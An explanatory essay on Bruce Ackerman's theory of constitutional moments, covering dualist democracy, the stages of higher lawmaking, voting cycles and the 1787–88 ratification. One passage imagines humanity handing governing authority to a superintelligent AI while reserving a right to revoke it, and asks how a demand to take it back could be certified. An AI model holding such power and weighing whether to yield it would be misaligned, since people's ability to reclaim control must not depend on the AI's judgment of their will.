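# Constitutional moments and higher lawmaking as a test of considered popular will

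## What problem was the idea of a constitutional moment meant to solve?

A constitutional moment is a period, usually of several years, in which a large and unusually attentive public changes its country's fundamental law. Bruce Ackerman (1984) set out this idea from American constitutional theory in *The Storrs Lectures*, which he gave at Yale Law School in 1983, and developed it in *We the People: Foundations* (1991). He wanted to solve two puzzles about American government. Unelected judges can overrule elected majorities, which looks undemocratic, and much of the present system of government arose without any formal amendment that would authorize it. Ackerman thought a single account of how a people makes its most serious decisions could solve both.

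### How Americans amend their Constitution, and how judges enforce it

Amending the US Constitution under Article V takes two steps, proposal and ratification. Two-thirds of the members present in each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, through either their legislatures or state conventions, as Congress chooses. Congress has proposed thirty-three amendments and the states have ratified twenty-seven, according to *Amending the Constitution* (2022), part of the US Government Publishing Office's annotated Constitution. The states have never required a convention to propose amendments, and Congress has chosen ratification by state conventions only once, for the amendment that ended Prohibition.

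The men who drafted Article V in 1787 had seen how hard it was to amend the Articles of Confederation, the country's first charter. Every state had to consent to any change, and attempts to let Congress tax imports failed for that reason. James Madison defended Article V's new thresholds as a middle course, hard enough to prevent careless change and easy enough to let people correct mistakes. Ratification still requires thirty-eight of the fifty states, so thirteen can block a change that the rest of the country wants.

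Once enough states have ratified, the Archivist of the United States certifies that the amendment is part of the Constitution. According to the National Archives' *Constitutional Amendment Process*, the Archivist's staff check that the papers are formally in order, but the Archivist makes no substantive ruling on whether a state's ratification was valid. Nobody in the procedure asks how many voters followed the debate or how firmly they hold their view, so the high thresholds have to serve as a substitute.

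Amendments matter so much because American courts enforce the Constitution against legislatures. Under the power of judicial review, a court can refuse to enforce a statute that conflicts with the Constitution. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), for example, five unelected Supreme Court justices struck down a law limiting bakers' working hours that New York's elected legislators had passed. Alexander Hamilton had defended judicial review in 1788 in *The Federalist*, the essays that he, Madison and John Jay wrote to win support for the Constitution. An opponent writing as "Brutus" feared it as an "uncontroulable power"; the Federal Judicial Center's *Cases that Shaped the Federal Courts* collects these early arguments. Chief Justice John Marshall then asserted the power for the Supreme Court in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803).

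Hamilton defended judicial review by arguing that judges who strike down a statute put the will of the people, as the Constitution declares it, ahead of the will of the people's agents, and so do not place themselves above the legislature. The legal scholar Alexander Bickel attacked this reasoning in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), in a passage with which Ackerman opens his lectures. Bickel wrote that "the people" in Hamilton's argument is an abstraction, and that when the Court strikes down a statute, it defeats "the representatives of the actual people of the here and now." He concluded that judicial review was a "countermajoritarian force," and that anyone who believed in democracy had to explain why it should exist.

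Bickel belonged to a school that urged judges to hold back, and his readers remembered the justices who had struck down parts of President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the economic program of the 1930s. He wanted to justify judicial review within limits, but by Ackerman's account he died before he found a justification that satisfied him. A contributor to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Supreme Court, disputed the contrast he drew, complaining that Bickel "wildly over-estimated" how democratic the rest of the American system is. But even if the rest of the system is less democratic than Bickel thought, that does not explain why nine judges should have the power to strike down laws.

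### Two kinds of democratic decision

Ackerman's reply to Bickel begins with a correction. Judges who strike down a statute rely on a text that majorities once approved, in the assemblies that proposed and ratified it. The conflict is between an earlier majority and a later one, and he renames it the "intertemporal difficulty." He then spells out the reasoning that makes the later majority look like the obvious winner:

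1. Other things being equal, courts should follow the last word of an elected assembly, since a people must be free to change its mind.
2. A decision by one fairly elected assembly never has more legitimacy than a decision by another.
3. So other things always are equal, and courts should always follow the last word.
4. Judicial review breaks this rule and is presumptively undemocratic.

Ackerman accepts the argument's opening premise but denies that legitimacy is the same at all times, and the rest of the argument fails without that assumption.

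Ackerman calls his alternative dualist democracy. *Dualist Democracy*, the opening chapter of the 1991 book, distinguishes decisions by the American people from decisions by their government. In normal politics, the government makes everyday decisions with authority from regular elections, while most citizens pay little attention. The people decide rarely, through higher lawmaking. A movement that wants to speak for them must persuade an extraordinary number of citizens to take its proposal more seriously than they usually take politics, give its opponents a fair chance to organize, and keep majority support while the argument goes on. Ackerman later divides this process into stages, from signaling to ratification. Winning an ordinary election does not authorize a government to undo what the people settled through higher lawmaking.

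Ackerman credits the distinction to *The Federalist*. Madison wrote there that American governments differ from ancient ones by "the total exclusion of the people in their collective capacity" from any share in running them. Yet he also defended the Constitution as something the people themselves would approve or reject. Ackerman reconciles the two passages by applying the first to normal politics and the second to higher lawmaking. In normal politics, the House, Senate and president each claim to speak for the people, and each has good reason to dispute the others' claims. *New Deals*, a review in The New Republic, argues that this underestimates the founders, who hoped that ordinary representatives would also deliberate in a public spirit. Ackerman's account allows for that hope, so the disagreement is over how much such deliberation to expect.

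For Ackerman, legitimacy varies because people's attention to politics varies. His typical voter is the "private citizen," who cares about the country and would not defend a policy merely because it benefited them. This voter falls between the "perfect privatist," who hears "What is good for the country?" as "What is good for me?", and the "perfectly public citizen," who would give up everything for the republic. A divorce or a lost job disrupts the private citizen's life in a way that the next election will not. Learning even the basic facts of a national question takes work, and most people usually have other things to do. Normal politics therefore suffers from apathy, ignorance and selfishness.

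Ackerman imagines curing these by force, through a law that makes every adult spend an hour or two discussing public affairs every day or so, with specially trained citizens to lead the less enlightened. He calls this coercive democracy and finds it chilling. In a free society people decide for themselves how much of their lives to give to politics, and the society has to live with the result. The New Republic's reviewer objected that better schools, simpler voter registration and a more serious press would produce more public deliberation without compelling anyone, and that three great episodes in two hundred years are a poor record for a democracy. The reviewer also doubted the sharp line between the two kinds of politics and suggested a continuum. This criticism is fair, because if engagement comes in degrees, any point at which a movement starts to speak for "the people" is partly a convention,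 and someone has to defend the choice of that point.

Private citizens who do become alarmed also need a way to show one another that they are serious without abandoning their private lives, since anyone can claim to be serious. Ackerman's answer is what he calls differential sacrifice. A movement that aims at fundamental change spends energy it could have used to win smaller, more immediate benefits for its followers, and giving up those benefits is evidence of conviction. He compares this to marriage, where a couple give their promises more weight than private assurances by accepting heavy penalties if they later break them. He acknowledges that the movement's members have some self-interest, but because nobody can inspect motives, he looks for a public sacrifice instead.

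A movement's years of effort would be wasted if the next legislature could quietly undo its victory by statute, so Ackerman gives judges the job of protecting the result after the movement's supporters have gone home. When judges strike down a statute, they enforce the people's earlier decision against officials who speak only for normal politics. They also alert a distracted public that its representatives are attempting something few movements in American history have had the standing to do. Citizens can then mobilize behind the change or let the old principle stand. Ackerman calls this the Court's "preservationist function," a phrase quoted in *Abstract Democracy*, Sandalow's 1992 review of the book.

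Critics argued that Article V is so cumbersome that the public can rarely use its right to overrule the Court by amendment. Ackerman replies that when politicians fail to amend the Constitution, the failure reflects how hard it is to rouse a majority of busy people. This reply works when the public is indifferent, but not when a large, aroused majority loses because thirteen states hold out. In that case, the defense of judicial review depends on the people having some other way to change their fundamental law, and Ackerman believes that Americans have found one.

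### The two views he rejects

Ackerman calls most twentieth-century American constitutional scholars monists, or "levellers" in his lectures. A monist holds that the winners of the last fair election may make whatever law they like until the next one, provided they do not rig or cancel it. The model is the British Parliament, and any check on the winners between elections needs special justification. The constitutional scholar John Ely offered one when he argued that judges should mainly keep the political process open and fair.

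Ackerman sees merit in monism because it doesn't force people to attend meetings and it regularly removes politicians from office. But he objects that monists have no way to distinguish one election from another. Under monism, a candidate who wins 51 to 49 when every voter chooses by the candidates' smiles has the same authority as one who wins by that margin after a contest over slavery. Monism also lets full-time politicians and organized interests use the people's whole lawmaking power before the people notice, and by then it may be too late to undo the damage.

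Those whom Ackerman calls rights foundationalists object from the other side. They hold that certain rights stand above any popular decision, however careful. *We the Exceptional American People* (Fleming, 1994) describes Ackerman's opposing view that the Constitution is "democratic first, rights-protecting second". On this view, courts protect a right because the people once adopted it, and the people may repeal it the same way. Ackerman's main evidence is that Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that touches its principle of human dignity or its basic democratic order, while the American Constitution entrenches only the equal representation of states in the Senate and, until 1808, protections for the slave trade. He reasons that if Americans had believed some rights were beyond the people's power to repeal, they would have entrenched them.

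Fleming calls this a rigged test. A strong and lasting majority can eventually change any constitution, entrenched or not, but its power to do so does not make the change legitimate. He is right that the missing clause proves less than Ackerman wants. Its absence shows that American law does not expressly bar repealing, say, freedom of speech, but it does not show that the people would be within their rights to do so. Judges can use dualism to identify whose decision they are enforcing, but whether a decision deserves obedience because the people made it with care is a separate question that the comparison with Germany does not settle.

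### Deciding without the formal procedure

The other puzzle is how far American government has moved from the constitutional text. Sandalow, who has many doubts about Ackerman's solution, describes the problem bluntly. Congress was supposed to exercise a short list of powers but now acts, for practical purposes, as the legislature of a single unified nation. Presidents have far more power than the founders' idea of an executive would allow. Independent agencies write rules, enforce them and judge disputes under them. The states have become something like local governments. The founders understood Congress's power over interstate commerce to leave large parts of economic life to the states alone, but federal authority over the economy is now almost complete. No amendment made that change, which the Supreme Court resisted before giving way in 1937.

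Lawyers customarily told a story that removed the puzzle. As Ackerman retells it, John Marshall correctly read the national government's powers broadly in the early nineteenth century, later justices strayed by writing free-market economics into the law, and in 1937 the Court returned to his reading. Ackerman calls this a myth of rediscovery. He thinks the justices who resisted Roosevelt had respectable grounds in the older law, and that the voters who supported the New Deal created something new. He also argues that Americans had made their fundamental law by irregular means before, in 1787, when the Philadelphia Convention bypassed the existing rule of unanimity, and again after the Civil War.

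Ackerman's critics offered simpler explanations. The New Republic's reviewer held that an unwritten amendment is no amendment, and that ordinary interpretation can justify the New Deal. Once the economy is national, a strike at a Pennsylvania steel company affects the whole country, so the power over interstate commerce reaches further than it did, with no change in the words. Sandalow agreed with Ackerman that Article V cannot account for what happened, but thought that slow evolution through many institutions would explain it at least as well as a few great popular decisions. These explanations show that a lawyer can accept the modern American state without believing that the people approved it in the 1930s. They leave open whether the people did approve it, and Ackerman's theory depends mostly on that historical question. Ackerman also needs a test that his critics do not, because once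 he allows a people to change its constitution outside the written procedure, he can no longer rely on Article V's thresholds to separate a real popular decision from a politician's inflated claim to a mandate.

The same need would arise in a case no constitution has yet faced. Suppose that humanity gave the authority to govern to a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution, but reserved the right to take it back, and that people now demand it back. Revocation would undo an arrangement that humanity itself chose, perhaps after long argument, so an earlier decision again conflicts with a later one. A monist would simply follow the latest vote. But a vote in a bad year might reflect only a passing mood, and those who gave the authority away may have wanted protection against that. Someone must therefore determine whether the demand is a settled judgment,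 meaning a view that people have reached through informed argument and still hold after renewed challenge. Certifying it here means establishing this by a public test that people agreed on beforehand, and Ackerman's stages are one candidate for the test.

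## What are the stages, and what is each supposed to prove?

Ackerman sets out the stages in the tenth chapter of *Foundations*. A movement that wants to change the fundamental law must signal its seriousness, make a definite proposal, keep its support through years of mobilized deliberation, and see the change become law. He calls the last stage codification, after its legal result. His later books call it ratification, a more useful name because the stage depends on voters backing the change until the institutions that resist it give way.

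Each stage is meant to correct a defect in everyday opinion. As Torke explains in *"Grand Theory" and Constitutional Change* (1993), Ackerman calls votes in normal politics "soft" because voters give them little attention. A majority made of soft votes can choose a government, but Ackerman doesn't think it can change a constitution.

Lawyers and political scientists already had other ways to tell when a people has changed its law, which *Ackermania!* (Landry, 1992) arranges on a spectrum. At one end is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who described how a political ideology gradually wins over a whole society. An observer who follows Gramsci looks at what people have come to believe and ignores procedure. At the other end is Article V, which specifies who must vote and by what majority. Ackerman's stages fall between the two, since they require more than a change in the public mood but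 leave far more to judgment than a count of state legislatures does.

### Signaling

*Transformations* (1998), the second volume of *We the People*, opens with a speech by an imaginary reformer who tells Americans that the country is drifting, that its leaders are compromised and that the people must retake control of their government. Ackerman remarks that people have made such appeals continually since the first English colonists arrived. Most of them spoke for very few others, so the first task is to identify the movements that deserve a hearing.

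In his 1984 lectures, Ackerman described a would-be leader who says that the government is betraying the public good, and that he and his comrades have the virtue to do better. Neither claim is worth much until followers give their concrete assent, and until then he is "only a leader in search of a revolution."

At the signaling stage, popular assent becomes large and serious enough to put fundamental change on the public agenda. Torke sums up the requirement as a "broad, deep, and decisive shift" in how a significant number of voters approach politics. A movement can meet one of these three conditions and fail another.

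Depth concerns the quality of support. According to *The Ghost of Liberalism Past* (Sherry 1992), supporters must have reached what Ackerman calls a considered judgment. They must weigh the rights of citizens and the permanent interests of the community, a standard he adapts from *The Federalist*, and not merely present their private interests in public language. This requirement addresses apathy and selfishness. A candidate who wins in a landslide because the economy is booming has hardly any deep support, despite receiving millions of votes.

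Breadth is the number of people who support a movement, and Landry describes a threshold it must reach before the movement earns the right to redefine fundamental principles. A few thousand well-informed activists willing to go to prison for the cause would meet the demand for depth but not for breadth.

Decisiveness is meant to rule out support that depends on a lucky choice of opponent. Voters can back a movement only because its rival is worse. If the incumbent party is caught in a scandal, for example, a reform party may win easily even though the same voters might have preferred a third course that was not on the ballot. Ackerman therefore asks that the movement's position "decisively defeat all the plausible alternatives in a series of pairwise comparisons" (quoted by Sherry).

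Sherry notes that Ackerman himself considers ordinary voting an inadequate signal, but the only concrete substitutes he suggests are the obstacles of Article V and perhaps a national referendum. Neither would guarantee a considered judgment or a pairwise winner. Her objection is part of a broader complaint that nobody can tell when a movement has met the requirements. The pairwise test has another problem, which would remain even if an observer knew exactly what every voter thought.

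### When no option can win

Suppose 100 voters must decide whether to keep a constitution, amend it in one important respect, or replace it. Forty are cautious and want as little change as possible. Thirty-five are reformers who prefer amendment but would take a new constitution over the present one. The remaining twenty-five are radicals who want replacement and rank amendment last, because they expect a half-measure to reduce the pressure for real change.

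| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cautious voters | Keep | Amend | Replace |
| 35 reformers | Amend | Replace | Keep |
| 25 radicals | Replace | Keep | Amend |

Now compare the options two at a time:

- Keep against amend: the cautious voters and the radicals prefer to keep, so keep wins 65 to 35.
- Amend against replace: the cautious voters and the reformers prefer to amend, so amend wins 75 to 25.
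- Replace against keep: the reformers and the radicals prefer to replace, so replace wins 60 to 40.

A proposal must beat both of its rivals to pass the pairwise test. Keep loses to replace, replace loses to amend, and amend loses to keep, so no option passes. Campaigning won't help while the voters hold these views. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century.

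Each of the hundred voters ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences are inconsistent. This could happen even if no voter were apathetic, ignorant or selfish, and even after years of argument. If "the people want X" means that a majority prefers X to each of the other options, then it is false for every option. So perfect depth and breadth do not ensure that a people has one will.

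This doesn't refute Ackerman's theory, since he holds that the people speak rarely, and a cycle would be one reason for their silence. But it does limit what an observer may conclude when a movement fails the test. In the example, the old constitution stays in force because no alternative has passed. That doesn't mean the people chose to keep it, since sixty of the hundred would trade it for a new one.

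A yes-or-no vote conceals cycles in majority preferences. Stearns (2012), in *Direct (Anti-)Democracy*, notes that scholars disagree over whether ballot measures or legislatures are better at preventing results that mask these cycles. He also rejects the common assumption that the voting mechanism itself makes a ballot measure more democratic than legislation.

Ackerman's own plan for reform illustrates the danger. In the 1991 book he proposed an addition to Article V, which Torke reprints. A second-term president could propose an amendment to Congress. If two-thirds of both houses approved, it would go on the ballot at the next two presidential elections and become law if three-fifths of those voting approved it each time. Suppose a president sends the voters "replace", and it wins 60 percent both times because nobody changes their mind. It becomes law, although three-quarters of the same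 voters would have preferred an amendment. The second vote protects against passing enthusiasm but can't detect a stable cycle, which would show up only if the ballot also asked about the third option.

Cycles do not have to arise. In the 1940s, the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces a winner, ties aside, when the options lie along a single scale and each voter likes an option less the further it is from his favorite. The radicals don't fit this pattern because they rank the middle option last. If years of argument persuaded them to prefer amend to keep, amend would beat keep 60 to 40 and still beat replace 75 to 25, so it would pass.

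That possibility makes the order of Ackerman's stages awkward. He asks for decisive support at the signaling stage, before the long public argument that might produce it and before the movement has a definite proposal, so voters can compare only rough directions. A more careful version of the scheme would repeat the pairwise test at the end, on the actual text.

### Proposal and mobilized deliberation

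The imaginary reformer in *Transformations* wants to "bring the law in line with the promise of American life." That goal is too vague for voters to oppose or courts to apply. Two people could support it while one wanted old-age pensions and the other lower taxes. The proposal stage removes this vagueness. Landry says a formal proposal must define the contours of the change, and Sherry adds that it must be concrete enough for people to reason about. A movement fails this stage if it wins office on a slogan and then claims that voters endorsed whatever it does next.

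A proposal with definite text can still leave its principle unclear. In Ackerman's later books, the most important proposals are often statutes, which can be too detailed to serve as fundamental law. Jack Balkin, who otherwise admires the trilogy, raised this difficulty in *Bruce 3.0* (Balkinization, 2014). Landmark statutes contain rules, subrules, exceptions and compromises, so a judge who treats one as the people's decision must extract a general principle that may appear nowhere in the text. Voters who supported the statute may have had different principles in mind, so even after the vote it can be unclear which principle they approved.

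Once there is a definite proposal, the wider public has to argue about it. Ackerman expects this mobilized deliberation to last a few years. Apathy will give way to concern, he writes, ignorance to information, and selfishness to serious reflection on the country's future, all through "hundreds of millions of arguments, counterarguments, insults, imprecations." Sherry, who quotes the passage, objects that he assumes the change will happen and never explains how to check whether it has.

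Ackerman's claims about apathy and ignorance are easier to believe than his claim about selfishness. A long public quarrel makes a subject hard to avoid, and people who hear the same proposal attacked and defended for years will probably learn something about it. It is much less clear why they would become less selfish. A factory owner who follows a debate over labor law for three years may just learn more exactly how much the law will cost him. Ackerman's idea of differential sacrifice covers activists, who give up time and smaller victories for the cause, but most voters in this stage sacrifice very little.

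The contest itself therefore matters most. Opponents must have a fair chance to organize, and voters must get more than one opportunity to turn against the movement. A proposal has skipped this stage, however large its majority, if it goes from announcement to enactment in a few excited weeks or if its critics could not campaign.

A movement can also go through the contest honestly and lose. In a later essay, *Constitutional Economics/Constitutional Politics*, Ackerman (1999) gives the example of Newt Gingrich, who led the Republicans who won the House of Representatives in 1994 on the "Contract with America," a program that aimed to undo much of the welfare state. Ackerman opposed the program but admired the skill and seriousness with which its sponsors had mobilized support. In his view, they failed because they could not win the support of a mobilized majority of the country. He therefore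 does not treat a movement's energy, or his own opinion of its aims, as proof that the people have spoken.

### Ratification

Repeated support in the third stage shows that a majority wants the change. In the fourth stage, the change becomes part of the law that binds later governments. If there is no written amendment to do this, the Supreme Court must do it in its opinions, as Sherry explains, so that later judges have something to interpret and protect. Ratification also matters because public attention fades, and without an authoritative record the next generation of politicians could describe the decision however they liked.

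Ackerman's 1984 lectures help explain why the process needs an end. Successful revolutionaries face an embarrassment because rivals can copy their methods. One response is what he calls permanent revolution, in which the leaders keep claiming to embody the people and treat anyone in their way as an enemy. Another is revolutionary amnesia, in which they forget how they came to power and insist that the law is the law. He credits *The Federalist* with a better answer, which is to divide normal politics from higher lawmaking. Ratification then closes a period of higher lawmaking without ruling out another.

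A movement fails at this stage if the institutions that resist it outlast its support. For example, the courts may keep striking down its laws while voters tire of the dispute and return to private life. The movement may have had a real majority for a time, but not for long enough to make higher law.

### The five-phase version

Ackerman's later books rearranged the scheme. In lectures on the civil rights era, he said that the great American transformations passed through five phases, which were signaling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. emptywheel's *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026), a legal and political blog post, quotes the passage. Mobilized deliberation no longer has its own phase. Elections now supply most of the evidence of popular will, and public argument takes place through them.

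Signaling and proposing work much as before. In the triggering phase, an election gives the movement the authority to enact its program over resistance. Voters can reject or confirm the program at a later election, after opponents have campaigned against it. In the consolidating phase, former opponents stop fighting the new principles and govern under them. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments*, a critic's account, gives a shorter sequence: a party proposes statutes that the Constitution, as people then read it, does not permit, the people vote that party into power, it enacts the program, and the opposition party acquiesces.

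The branches of government provide the other half of the test. Sandalow describes the pattern that Ackerman finds in both the New Deal and Reconstruction, the remaking of the country after the Civil War. Part of the government proposes a measure that breaks with the accepted understanding of the Constitution, and another branch resists. The reformers take the deadlock to the voters and win. They then threaten the resisting branch, which gives way.

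This arrangement is useful because it gives someone with power a reason to argue against change. A president or a court that blocks a popular program forces the movement to explain itself and to win again. When the resisting branch yields, its change of position is strong evidence of popular support because it had opposed the program. That evidence is weaker if the branch yields under threat. Justices who change course because Congress might add new members to the Court may be recognizing the people's judgment or protecting their institution, and the outcome looks the same in both cases.

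Balkin lists several further changes in Ackerman's 2014 volume on civil rights. In 1991 Ackerman had denied that the Supreme Court could act as a prophet pointing the way for the other branches, calling the idea "flatly inconsistent with the principles of dualist democracy." By 2014 he treated *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, as the signal that opened a period of higher lawmaking. By then he also distinguished full changes of constitutional regime from smaller "constitutional solutions," and he counted the civil rights revolution as one of these solutions.

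The civil rights period also fits poorly with the theory's time limit. Ackerman argued in 1999 that a period of higher lawmaking should finish within a decade or so. If it takes much longer, the people who end the argument are no longer the people who began it, and the change becomes hard to distinguish from the slow drift of normal politics. Yet Balkin counts twenty years from *Brown* to *Milliken v. Bradley*, the 1974 decision that closed the civil rights period, and observes that the public had changed in many respects by then. The theory thus allows roughly a few years to a decade, and one of its main later cases took about twice the maximum.

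In *We the People: Each and Every One*, Barnett concluded from the third volume that the process had become both complex and "highly variable," with no two informal amendments made in quite the same way. Some variation is reasonable, because institutions change and a test designed around the presidency of the 1930s would not have suited the 1780s. But each adjustment also makes it easier to fit the phases to a result the historian already believes is legitimate.

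### Article V or presidential leadership

The stages can run through two sets of institutions. Ackerman's classical route is the formal procedure of Article V. The president leads the alternative, which Torke calls "constitutional amendment, modern style" and which need not end in a formal amendment. The president claims a mandate for fundamental change, Congress passes statutes that existing doctrine forbids, and the Supreme Court resists and later gives way, often after the president has appointed new justices.

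In a preface for Spanish-speaking readers to *We The People I. Fundamentos de la historia constitucional estadounidense*, Ackerman (2015) compared the modern route with constitutional change in other countries. Beginning with Mexico in 1917, some social democratic movements wrote their vision of an active welfare state into new constitutions, while Roosevelt and Congress pursued the same goal by appointing justices who read the old text differently. Ackerman presents the choice between writing a new constitution and reinterpreting the old one as a basic question for comparative study.

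Landry reports that Ackerman concedes three faults in reinterpretation. Debate over a judicial nominee focuses less clearly on the proposed change than debate over an amendment does, and relying on appointments shifts power toward the president and away from the states. Sherry notes that Ackerman also admits that a bare majority of the Senate can confirm justices who go on to transform the law, even without persuasive evidence that a mobilized majority of Americans supports them. *Radical Constitutional Change*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, distinguishes pressure from "We the People," which sometimes leads to change driven by a president or Congress, from change that legal elites push for and then impose. A series of court appointments could belong to either kind, and it is impossible to tell which from the appointments alone.

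The classical route has the opposite weakness. It produces an unmistakable legal text but does not measure public engagement. A contributor to a 2014 Balkinization symposium made this point against the legal scholar John McGinnis, who had argued that formal amendments carry reliable "indicia of quality." The contributor argued that the Twenty-fourth Amendment, which banned poll taxes in federal elections, "slipped through national and state legislatures" in a contrived way, while the Voting Rights Act of 1965 drew broad and self-conscious public involvement. If that is right, an ordinary statute can rest on more public deliberation than a formal amendment, though one comparison cannot show that statutes usually do, and most plainly don't.

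### Why Ackerman does not simply ask for more votes

A simpler test would drop the stages and require a very large majority. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic argument for this approach to constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In a group of *N* people where *k* must agree before the group can act, each member faces two expected costs. *E(k)* is the harm from decisions that others make against his will, which falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at *k = N*, because he then has a veto. *D(k)* is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with *k*, and steeply toward the end because each of the last holdouts can demand concessions. The best rule for everyday decisions is the *k* that minimizes *E(k) + D(k)*. For choosing the rules themselves, Buchanan and Tullock took unanimous consent as the ideal.

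In a 1999 essay, Ackerman responds to Dennis Mueller, an economist working in this tradition, who had asked why *We the People* looks so different from the tradition's models. Ackerman first argues that unanimity is fair only if people have a just claim to what they already hold. Otherwise, it lets "the beneficiaries of injustice" veto any effort to stop them. Mueller had also asked whether the North might have done better to buy the South's slaves and avoid the Civil War. Ackerman objects that this skips the question Americans were fighting about, which was whether anyone had a right to payment for human beings. The Fourteenth Amendment settled that question by forbidding compensation.

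The two approaches also differ over what voters are like. The economists assume that every voter is a perfect privatist, who pursues only private advantage. One vote almost never decides an election, so such a voter has little reason to study the issues, and economists call his ignorance rational. Ackerman's private citizen can be roused to think about the country, so a long argument in stages can improve his judgment. Under the economists' assumptions, the stages would be pointless, and a high threshold would be the only protection against voters.

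Ackerman also views movements differently. Economists have many terms for what goes wrong in collective action, such as "free-riding," when people enjoy the benefits of a group's work without contributing. Ackerman thinks they lack terms for movements that try to put government on a more moral course.

A high threshold would also disqualify much of the history he relies on. By his own estimate, only the New Deal won a substantial majority, and even that was not overwhelming. A slim majority probably supported the Fourteenth Amendment if one counts the votes of newly enfranchised Black Southerners, as he says one should. He is less sure that the founders won a majority of their narrow electorate, though he thinks it possible.

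Ackerman finds these margins impressive because of where the movements started. He suggests that Washington in 1774, Lincoln in 1853 and Roosevelt in 1927 would have been shocked to learn how far their causes would advance within fifteen years. Defenders of the existing order begin with more money and social respect. If they repeatedly try and fail to stop a movement, its survival is "a telling indication of civic seriousness." By this reasoning, 52 percent support after a decade of organized opposition is better evidence of considered popular will than 70 percent in a sudden referendum.

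The argument is strong for a movement that starts as an underdog. It weakens once the movement controls the government, because it can then reward its supporters. The economic historian Robert Higgs dismissed Roosevelt's victories as "de facto vote-buying" on these grounds. The argument is also in tension with the rest of Ackerman's theory. In the 1999 essay he calls the status quo "simply a brute fact" that may conceal injustice, but a dualist believes that part of the status quo, the existing constitution, records an earlier considered judgment of the people. A narrow majority may have a good claim against an unjust distribution of property that nobody chose, but it needs a better one against an arrangement that an earlier public debated for years and adopted. Ackerman's answer must be that the later public has deliberated at least as well, so his case depends almost entirely on the quality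 of that deliberation.

No procedure measures that quality perfectly, and the 1999 essay uses two statistical terms for the errors. A false positive occurs when the system recognizes a decision by the people although no movement has anything like the necessary support. A false negative occurs when the system rejects a mobilized majority. Mueller wanted a constitutional convention every twenty-five years. Ackerman replied that scheduled conventions would usually meet when the public was inattentive, letting interest groups write their wishes into the Constitution. James Madison had rejected a similar plan in *The Federalist*.

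Ackerman's preferred reform, which requires two national votes four years apart, errs in the other direction. He chose the interval to make it hard for politicians to predict which party the change would favor, so that they would hesitate to exploit a momentary enthusiasm. His 1991 text required a three-fifths vote, but by 1999 he described the requirement as a simple majority, and Mueller had persuaded him that a simple majority might suffice in the Senate as well. Even so, he admitted that the plan would block some movements that deserved to win. He considered this a very serious failing, because citizens who sustain a majority for years and see the government carry on as if nothing had happened may lose confidence in public life altogether.

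## Did the people decide in 1787–88 and in 1866–68?

Ackerman took his stages from American history, and two of his three main cases produced new constitutional text. The framers replaced the Articles of Confederation in 1787–88. After the Civil War, the Republicans who controlled Congress added the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects national citizenship and guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. Both groups departed from the existing rules for changing fundamental law and claimed that the people had authorized them to do so. Whether that claim is true depends on who could vote, how many did, how close the result was and whether opponents were free to say no.

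### Nine conventions in place of thirteen legislatures

Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation required Congress and all thirteen state legislatures to approve any change. Rhode Island refused to send delegates to Philadelphia, so nobody expected its legislature to approve the result. The historian Jack Rakove, in *The Super-Legality of the Constitution* (1999), adds that the legislatures would have had to vote away some of their own power. The Philadelphia convention avoided both obstacles. Under its draft, the Constitution would take effect once specially elected conventions in nine states had ratified it, and it would bind only the states that ratified.

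Congress had called the convention for "the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation." In his 1984 lectures, Ackerman accepts that lawyers could plausibly defend the decision to write a new constitution anyway, because the delegates also held commissions from their states, most of which did not repeat Congress's limit. He finds no such defense for the nine-state rule, and Madison conceded in *The Federalist* that it departed from the Articles.

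The Founding fits the five-phase version of Ackerman's scheme fairly well. Reformers signaled their seriousness by persuading Congress and twelve legislatures to support a convention, which proposed the Constitution. Congress sent the draft to the states, whose legislatures triggered ratification by calling elections for conventions. Eleven states had ratified by the end of July 1788. North Carolina and Rhode Island held out until 1789 and 1790, and their agreement consolidated the new order.

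### Who voted, and how close the conventions were

Most states allowed only men who owned property or paid taxes to vote. Hardly any women could vote, and enslaved people, who made up nearly a fifth of the population, could not vote. New York relaxed its rules for the election of convention delegates and let every free adult male citizen vote.

Turnout records are incomplete. The historian Charles Beard estimated in 1913 that about 160,000 men voted for delegates and that about three-quarters of adult men did not, because they were indifferent or disqualified. Beard wanted to show that a propertied minority had imposed the Constitution, and later historians became skeptical of his premises. But if his estimate is even roughly right, it is hard to argue that the public was extraordinarily mobilized. Sherry raises this doubt about both the Founding and Reconstruction, suggesting that organized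 elites pushed their proposals through without unusually wide or deep popular participation.

Delaware, New Jersey and Georgia ratified unanimously. In other states, a handful of delegates decided the outcome:

| Convention | Date | For | Against | Switches that would have prevented a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | February 1788 | 187 | 168 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | June 1788 | 57 | 47 | 5 |
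| Virginia | June 1788 | 89 | 79 | 5 |
| New York | July 1788 | 30 | 27 | 2 |
| Rhode Island | May 1790 | 34 | 32 | 1 |

New Hampshire was the ninth state to ratify, which put the Constitution into effect, but a union without Virginia and New York would have been weak and geographically divided. Rhode Island held a referendum in March 1788, and voters rejected the Constitution by more than ten to one, although many supporters boycotted the vote.

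Ackerman does not require a landslide, so close votes are not a defect in themselves, and they suggest that delegates took the arguments seriously. New Hampshire's convention met in February 1788, adjourned because supporters feared defeat, and ratified when it met again in June. In Massachusetts, supporters won over doubtful delegates by agreeing to recommend amendments. Pennsylvania's record is worse. Opponents in its assembly stayed away to prevent a quorum, and a crowd dragged two of them back so that the assembly could call a convention, which ratified within three months of the draft's publication.

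The ratifying conventions also did not test every plausible alternative. They could recommend amendments, but they had to accept or reject the text as it stood. Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who had refused to sign the Constitution, wanted a second national convention to revise it in response to public objections. Madison called this course "infinitely precarious" and worked to prevent it. A majority of voters might have preferred a revised constitution to both the draft and the Articles, but the ratification votes could not show whether they did.

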